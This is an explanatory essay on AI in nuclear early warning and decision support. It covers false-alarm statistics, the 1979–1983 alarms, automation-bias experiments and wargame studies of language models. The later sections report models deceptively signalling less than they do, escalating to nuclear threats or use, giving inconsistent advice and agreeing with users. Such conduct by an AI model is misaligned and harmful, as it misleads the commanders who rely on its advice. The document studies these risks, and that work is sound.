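| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 9 to 50 per cent. Improving detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent would leave it at 9 per cent, because missed attacks don't make the alarms unreliable. A change in leaders' beliefs can matter more than either improvement. If they think in a crisis that an attack is a hundred times likelier than usual, an alarm from the original system means a 91 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensors and data are the same.

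This reasoning would be correct if the crisis really had made an attack a hundred times more likely. If the true prior was still 1 in 100,000, the leaders would be treating a 9 per cent chance as near certainty. Software that forecasts a rival's intentions can therefore do as much harm or good as software that reads the sensors. The KGB's RYAN model supplied this kind of prior.

Better sensors can also make a mistaken launch more likely, because leaders have more reason to believe each alarm. Suppose a leader would launch if the chance of attack reached 40 per cent. Under the original system, an alarm means only a 9 per cent chance of attack, so this leader would ignore all 1,000 false alarms. The improved system gives only 100 false alarms over the same period, but each alarm now means a 50 per cent chance, so the leader would launch on every one. The improvement reduces the risk of a mistaken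 launch only if leaders keep checking alarms even when they have more reason to believe them.

A second sensor is the most powerful check. If a radar has the same error rates as the satellites, its errors are independent of theirs, and it detects nothing after a satellite alarm, the chance of attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. In a crisis, with the higher prior, it falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. If the radar also detects missiles, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent even with the low prior. On Blair's timeline, the radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, which is a strong reason for a president to wait for it.

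### Shared faults and missing data

The 99.9 per cent figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the false alarms start in a computer that handles data from both sensors, so that both displays show missiles whenever it fails. Two matching alarms would then mean only about a 16 per cent chance of attack. Leaders who did not know about the shared computer would think an attack was almost certain.

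Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 STRATCOM instruction and found that the same satellites and ground stations serve both nuclear warning and regional warning for conventional forces. A fault in them could therefore affect both. An AI program that fused all the data would add another shared component, as would training two companies' programs on the same simulations.

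The false-alarm rate also depends on where operators set the threshold. The STRATCOM instruction states they can adjust the balance between detection and false reports but can never eliminate false reports. It requires "unambiguous" information for nuclear warning, but for regional warning, where missiles may land within minutes, it prioritizes speed and explicitly accepts more false reports.

The rate of false alarms may also change in a crisis. In peacetime, operators in the regional system must take two separate actions to send a missile report, to prevent accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one. The instruction therefore allows crews to drop a safeguard against false reports when leaders are most likely to believe them. Hayes notes that the instruction may since have been replaced, but any warning organisation that wants faster reports in wartime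 faces a similar choice.

Nobody knows the error rates of a machine-learning system well. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need to observe about 30,000 attack-free days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can run simulations instead, but those include only the faults and natural events that somebody thought to add. Horowitz also warns that an enemy might tamper with the training data or try to deceive the sensors.

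Real data are less scarce for detecting launches. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the US base that runs the warning satellites, and combatants in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. A classifier can learn from real examples to distinguish a missile from a forest fire, but not to distinguish the start of a nuclear war from an unusual test. An officer who sees a single confidence score might not know which of these distinctions it refers to.

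### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American warning crews frequently dealt with ambiguous signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater report that only four incidents led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. Two of these incidents began with real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two originated inside the warning system. Nobody had ever convened the final level of conference, which would have brought in the president.

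On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The false warning spread through the system's normal operation. According to a memorandum to President Carter, which the National Security Archive has published, the system "properly and automatically transmits such warnings" to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Investigators tried but never reproduced the fault that had let the exercise data into the system, Wright (2016) writes in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*.

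PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made staff sceptical from the start. In the terms of the example, they had a low prior probability of attack and a second sensor that detected nothing.

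An AI classifier might well have made matters worse. Its developers would have had to train it on simulated attacks, so it would probably have classified the tape, which was also a simulation, as an attack with high confidence. A label marking exercise data, or an automatic comparison with the raw sensor readings, would have exposed the mistake, and neither requires machine learning.

It is uncertain how far up the chain of command the November alarm went. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* states that it woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to ring Carter when he learned that it was false. Wright dates the call to Brzezinski to June 1980. In a press report from the time, summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials said that the November alert had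 not seemed urgent enough to notify senior leaders. This fits Wright's date better, though the officials had an obvious motive for playing the alert down.

The next false alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and the Pentagon's command post began to receive reports of submarine-launched missiles.

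Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off under standard procedure. The bombers had stayed on the ground, where their crews could switch off the engines, but the command post's takeoff was more visible, and Soviet observers might have noticed it.

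NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack warning recurred. Engineers traced it to one faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages. In later testimony, the US government's audit office blamed lax testing as well as the chip (GAO, 1985).

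NORAD's analysis was right, but the chip corrupted the result afterwards, so a more intelligent analysis program would not have helped. Software at the receiving end could have detected that the numbers made no sense, though the officers there noticed within minutes. Most of the repairs were simple. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, added error-checking codes and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

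Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' output. They also asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack that began during a stream of false data. According to a history of the June alarms, also published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders that month not to move forces on computer-generated threat data without confirmation. The order made a false alert less likely but would have slowed the response to a real attack.

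On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko falsely reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In later interviews he said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

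Petrov had less reassurance than the American officers. Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack under the RYAN programme, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. An officer who shared the leadership's fears might have started with a much higher prior probability of attack. In the example, that would leave a 9 per cent chance of attack even after the radars had detected nothing. Petrov had to report before the radars could have detected anything.

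Of these alarms, the one in 1983 offers the best case for AI. A classifier that compared the flashes with real missile launches and took account of the sun's position might have identified the reflections. But it would have needed examples of that unusual alignment of satellite, sun and cloud, which the designers of a new system might not have had. Without them, it could have classified the reflections as launches with high confidence. Petrov would then have had to doubt the software as well as the satellites, with no more time to decide.

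## How commanders use machine advice

Petrov's equipment gave him a warning of a missile attack, which he could believe or reject. Newer decision-support tools also offer forecasts and ranked options, so they influence which choices a commander considers. The software can therefore largely determine a decision even when the commander is free to reject everything on the screen.

### Three strikes and no option to wait

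Suppose state B starts moving missile launchers out of their bases during a crisis with state A. A's leader asks for options, and a planning tool shows three possible strikes, each with an estimate of the chance that B will then use nuclear weapons. The tool does not show a fourth option, waiting a day while A disperses its own aircraft. For now, we can assume the estimates are correct.

| Option | Chance that B uses nuclear weapons | On the screen? |
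|---|---|---|
| Destroy the launchers | 30% | Yes |
| Destroy their command post | 20% | Yes |
| Destroy one air base as a warning | 8% | Yes |
| Wait a day and disperse aircraft | 3% | No |

The tool ranks a strike on the air base first, at a risk of 8 per cent. That is more than twice the risk of waiting, which the screen leaves out, but it looks cautious next to an option at 30 per cent. A leader could check every number, reject the tool's ranking and still order a strike, because waiting isn't listed. If B really were about to attack, waiting might carry a risk of 12 per cent and leaving it out would do no harm, but the leader can't tell from the screen whether that is the case.

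A tool can leave out the option of waiting because its designers gave it a narrower job. Maven proposes aircraft and weapons after a user has selected a target, so its proposals don't address whether to strike. The number of targets that software finds may also push commanders towards action. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armed forces have held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky gives no data on whether commanders with such software attack more.

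The ranking depends on what the designers set the tool to optimise. If they had chosen the number of launchers destroyed, the most dangerous option would have come first. The single figures also leave out the uncertainty in the estimates. The 8 per cent might stand for a range from 2 to 25, and the 3 per cent for one from 1 to 10. With those ranges, analysts could not be sure that waiting was safer, but they would know that the evidence for the tool's ranking was weak.

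Overruling the tool can also take more time than a leader has. Approving the first option may take one click, while asking staff to work out another may take 20 minutes, which is too long for a leader who has 15 minutes left. Fear of blame could push leaders either toward or away from the machine's advice. Lushenko (2026) argues in *AI, trust, and the war room* that leaders who adopted a machine's recommendation and lost a war could face censure or removal. An officer who overruled a recommendation that proved correct would presumably face awkward questions too.

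In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin describes an extreme case in which an automated chain starts with satellites and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human still decides, but has "no information on which to base a decision" except what the system provides.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

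Trusting a machine too much or too little can cause deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system killed three people in total. Its automated tracking and identification failed, and its operators routinely left it on automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

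Making a machine more accurate does not necessarily fix automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators might therefore scrutinize a warning program least when it first fails after ten years of perfect performance.

### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more images, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

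In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also scored each participant's background in AI based on knowledge, familiarity and experience.

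People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve is fairly shallow, and it measures reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. It also doesn't establish that AI expertise makes people good judges of their own work with AI. In two studies reported by RealKM (2025), 240 and 452 participants used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, and people with higher AI literacy tended to overestimate their performance.

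### Cadets and serving officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, because the general public does not run warning centres. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and civilians 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while civilians changed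 theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concluded that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the figure would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

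The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the civilians. The design may also have understated how prone both groups would be to automation bias at work. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The test always prompted participants for an answer, so it could not measure errors of omission.

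Evidence from serving personnel also suggests that soldiers do not simply follow machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a detailed replica of an AI military targeting system. The 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

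This is better evidence about military targeting than a test of cadets with pictures of aircraft. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a human, and participants could have trusted both too much. The gap disappeared when participants had more detail, but this does not show that the detail improved their decisions.

Conditions in a real war may differ from those in an experiment. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected combatants as targets in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. They also point out that if an organisation's standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. An experiment on individuals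 would not detect this kind of organisational fault.

Lushenko surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. They read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, whose features and results were varied at random, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when humans kept some control, and when international rules governed it. The survey measured attitudes towards a hypothetical technology, and officers might behave differently in a real crisis.

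### The case for machine advice

Robert Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI to work out how a war might escalate. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, opposes letting a computer decide on nuclear use. He proposes a model of China's leaders, aims and forces that would estimate how China might respond to each American option.

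In his example, the United States considers destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing. It also gives a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Planners who prepared only for the most likely response would overlook a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. The model could repeat the exercise for dozens of options, including some that a tired staff had not considered, and commanders would treat its output as "a single input".

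Software might also help against groupthink, in which members of a close group stop voicing doubts. A junior officer may hesitate to tell a president that the favoured plan is reckless, for fear of harming their career, but staff can instruct a program to argue against the plan. The benefit depends on how they use the program, because language models tend to agree with their users. A leader who asks one why a strike will work may only get more arguments in favour of it.

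Lin's cost-benefit test helps to show where such tools are safest. Lin considers an application lower-risk if:

- little depends on it;
- industry is already pursuing similar uses;
- people have time to review the output;
- there are clear criteria for judging it;
- operators can isolate it if it fails;
- there are ways to limit the damage.

Peters's model does fairly well on several of these in peacetime, when planners have weeks to question a forecast and can discard it. In a crisis, the stakes are enormous and planners may have little time to review it. The model does badly on clear criteria in both settings, because China and the United States have never had a nuclear exchange against which to score it. Nobody could tell from the record if the true chance of nuclear use were 3 or 30 per cent rather than 12.

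Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than humans can, refusing to use it would be irresponsible. It is hard to establish that AI can do this, but the accuracy of human experts is also unproven, so it is unfair to demand proof only for the software. Researchers could compare the two on conventional crises that neither had seen before, though success there might not carry over to nuclear ones. Until they do, the better argument for using AI is that it could widen the range of responses planners consider, even if no one trusts its probability estimates.

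### When a forecast becomes a story

Given a 2 per cent chance of a strike on Hawaii, a generative tool can write a briefing that describes the order of events, the Chinese leader's reasoning and the burning harbour. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, so the briefing could make the risk feel much larger than 2 per cent.

Adding detail to a scenario also makes it more convincing, even though it becomes less probable. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only a 17 per cent chance of happening. A reader who finds every step plausible may assume the ending is likely. A staff that reads such scenarios every week might come to treat escalation as normal and raise its forces' alert level as a precaution. If the rival then did the same, the forecast would seem to have come true.

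Stockholm researchers similarly warned in a 2025 SIPRI paper that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. These worries are plausible, but they are based mostly on general psychology and invented scenarios rather than observations of commanders. There is also some evidence of the opposite effect. In a Taiwan crisis wargame the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Staff officers can write vivid scenarios too, and a generative tool could just as easily describe a crisis ending peacefully if asked, although how models behave without that request is a separate question.

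### Changes to the screen and the procedure

The simplest way to fix the three-strike example is to always list waiting as an option, along with its risks and the time when it expires. None of the experiments with cadets or officers tested this, but it corrects the omission and takes almost no effort.

Experiments give some support for telling users how uncertain a system's advice is. The cadets responded to information about how well the adviser had been tested, which suggests that trained users can take account of a system's limits. The young civilians barely reacted to the same information, so a warning label alone may do little for an untrained minister. The experiments did not show participants numerical ranges, so they support ranges like those in the strike example only indirectly.

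The Israeli study found that explanations of AI advice reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. However, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues draw this warning from *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies from several fields. The most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and check it independently.

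That gives indirect support to dissenting analyses, in which a second team or program has to produce a case for a different interpretation of the same events. As with warning sensors, a second opinion adds little if it relies on the same model and data as the first. Users could also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft test. That test can't show how much this helps, because nobody ran it with the order reversed.

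Independent channels of information have the best evidence from real nuclear warnings, since direct sensor data helped expose the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Such incidents were few, but they involved real crews who did not know the outcome. Planners can apply the same principle by having at least one adviser prepare options without seeing the tool's list.

All of these checks depend on people who may be exhausted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing the software and its operators together, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests should include false alarms and real threats that the system misses, because a crew that has only seen the system succeed has had no practice in doubting it. A president with seven minutes to decide cannot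 commission a dissenting analysis, so staff would have to write the case for waiting before the crisis begins.

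## What language models advise in simulated crises

Commanders can already ask a language model for courses of action, but there is no record of nuclear wars to check its answers against. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated crises, as either a state's leader or an adviser, and counted how often they choose force.

The first well-known results came from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards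 answers people rate highly.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The comparison with human players is still valuable because the main 2026 studies don't include one.

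### Payne's nuclear game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and the rival's credibility, then predicted the rival's next move. Finally, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only after the turn. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden score, with 0 for a return to the starting lines and 1,000 for all-out war.

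Payne could measure bluffing because the simulation separated signals from actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of cases at higher levels. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, but a model that simply toned down its public statements when the stakes rose would produce the same numbers. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. It sometimes went further than it had announced at both low and high levels of escalation, and its rivals rated it the least credible of the three models.

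The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but under the game's accident rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and this turned both choices into all-out war. The only deliberate choice of all-out war was Gemini's, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according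 to its briefing, the enemy was about to launch.

The label "tactical nuclear use" is also misleading. That band starts with a limited strike, but it includes two steps higher on the ladder that are only threats, such as targeting the rival's cities and demanding surrender. A player could therefore cross the "use" threshold without firing a weapon. Payne reports that 95 per cent of games, or 20 of 21, crossed it. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for signals and threats. The share of games with an actual nuclear explosion was probably somewhat below 95 per cent but still high, because Payne counts only three occasions on which a player threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

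Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions. Threats seldom made a rival back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

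The rules of the game explain part of this. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost ground almost automatically, and no compromise could leave both sides better off. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that three allies would reconsider their security ties if the leader backed down.

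But the rules did not force either player to escalate. In the same alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, even though one side was slowly losing territory. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the game reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack and ended in 16 turns.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

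Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, including self-play, and in all eight with a deadline.

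In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns while its government faced overthrow in the scenario. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this campaign into all-out war.

Payne suspects that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this training. As Payne acknowledges, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without details of the training. If Payne is right, an armed force that tested a model on questions without time pressure could conclude that it was cautious and then get very different advice in a crisis.

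The evidence that deadlines caused the change is suggestive at best, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, while the deadline games included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. According to the briefing for the attack scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action", which could encourage escalation even without a deadline. A contest over rare earth minerals is better evidence, because nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario and crossed the tactical threshold in each. However, two games are very few, and the deadline came with a winner-takes-all rule. Running all seven scenarios with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

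### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which models give advice on one decision at a time. The test is a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis or war, and the other 75 cover arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them.

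The researchers inserted different countries into the scenarios and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use.

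In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and some officials want a high-yield nuclear strike in response. Gemini advised the United States to threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued, which many human advisers might agree with. Its rationale was that a first strike would be disproportionate, while a conventional response might not convey how serious the threat to the deterrent was.

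| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
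| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. But deterrence depends on threats, and a threat may be the right advice when a rival is destroying a state's nuclear weapons. The study has no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it cannot show whether 8 or 23 per cent is high.

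Inconsistency is a clearer problem. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that advice, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who already wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

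### Which country is asking

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. Across all eight models, 31 per cent of answers chose a nuclear option when the country was North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, 12 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option for North Korea 55 per cent of the time. North Korea had the highest rate in every model except Claude, whose highest rate was for Pakistan.

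Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different forces and doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models may therefore have been applying what they had learned about each state, but the researchers cannot tell whether the models did so correctly.

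This matters for forecasts of a rival's behaviour, such as the model of China's leaders that Peters proposed. The benchmark tested models' advice on what a state should do, not their predictions of what it would do. But if a model showed the same pattern in its forecasts, American staff who used it to play North Korea would face a much more warlike opponent than one modelled on their own country. That might be realistic, or it might lead them to overestimate the chance of an attack.

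Sentences that added pressure had smaller effects. The strongest version stated that the state's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. It raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. The researchers always added the sentences about survival and a strike together, so they could not measure the effect of either alone. They also did not test a deadline, so these small effects do not contradict Payne's result.

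A model's record on escalation did not reliably predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least likely to choose a nuclear option, yet it refused to cooperate in 54 per cent of arms control answers. Gemini and GLM refused about 70 per cent of the time. These rates may partly reflect the fact that the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

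Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) gives the same results and warns against treating them as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support. The results apply to the versions tested, and a new version could behave differently.

### Why the two studies disagree about nuclear use

Nuclear use was common in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers on the benchmark, but crossed the tactical threshold in all of Payne's deadline games.

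Some of the gap arises because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 separate decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. Reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. That is far above any rate in the benchmark, so most of the gap must come from the tests themselves.

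In Payne's game, a model saw its losses build up from turn to turn and could win by escalating further than its rival. On the benchmark, it gave advice once, nothing happened afterwards, and there was nothing to win. The options also differed. The benchmark had only one nuclear option, which in the scenario with China was a first strike. Payne's ladder had ten nuclear steps, with a limited strike on a military target in the middle. A limited strike may have looked moderate compared with the destruction of whole cities further up the ladder, much as the attack on the air base did in the earlier example of three strikes. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model both sets of options.

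A third experiment suggests that the goals AI players pursue strongly affect whether they escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first they set their own aims. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

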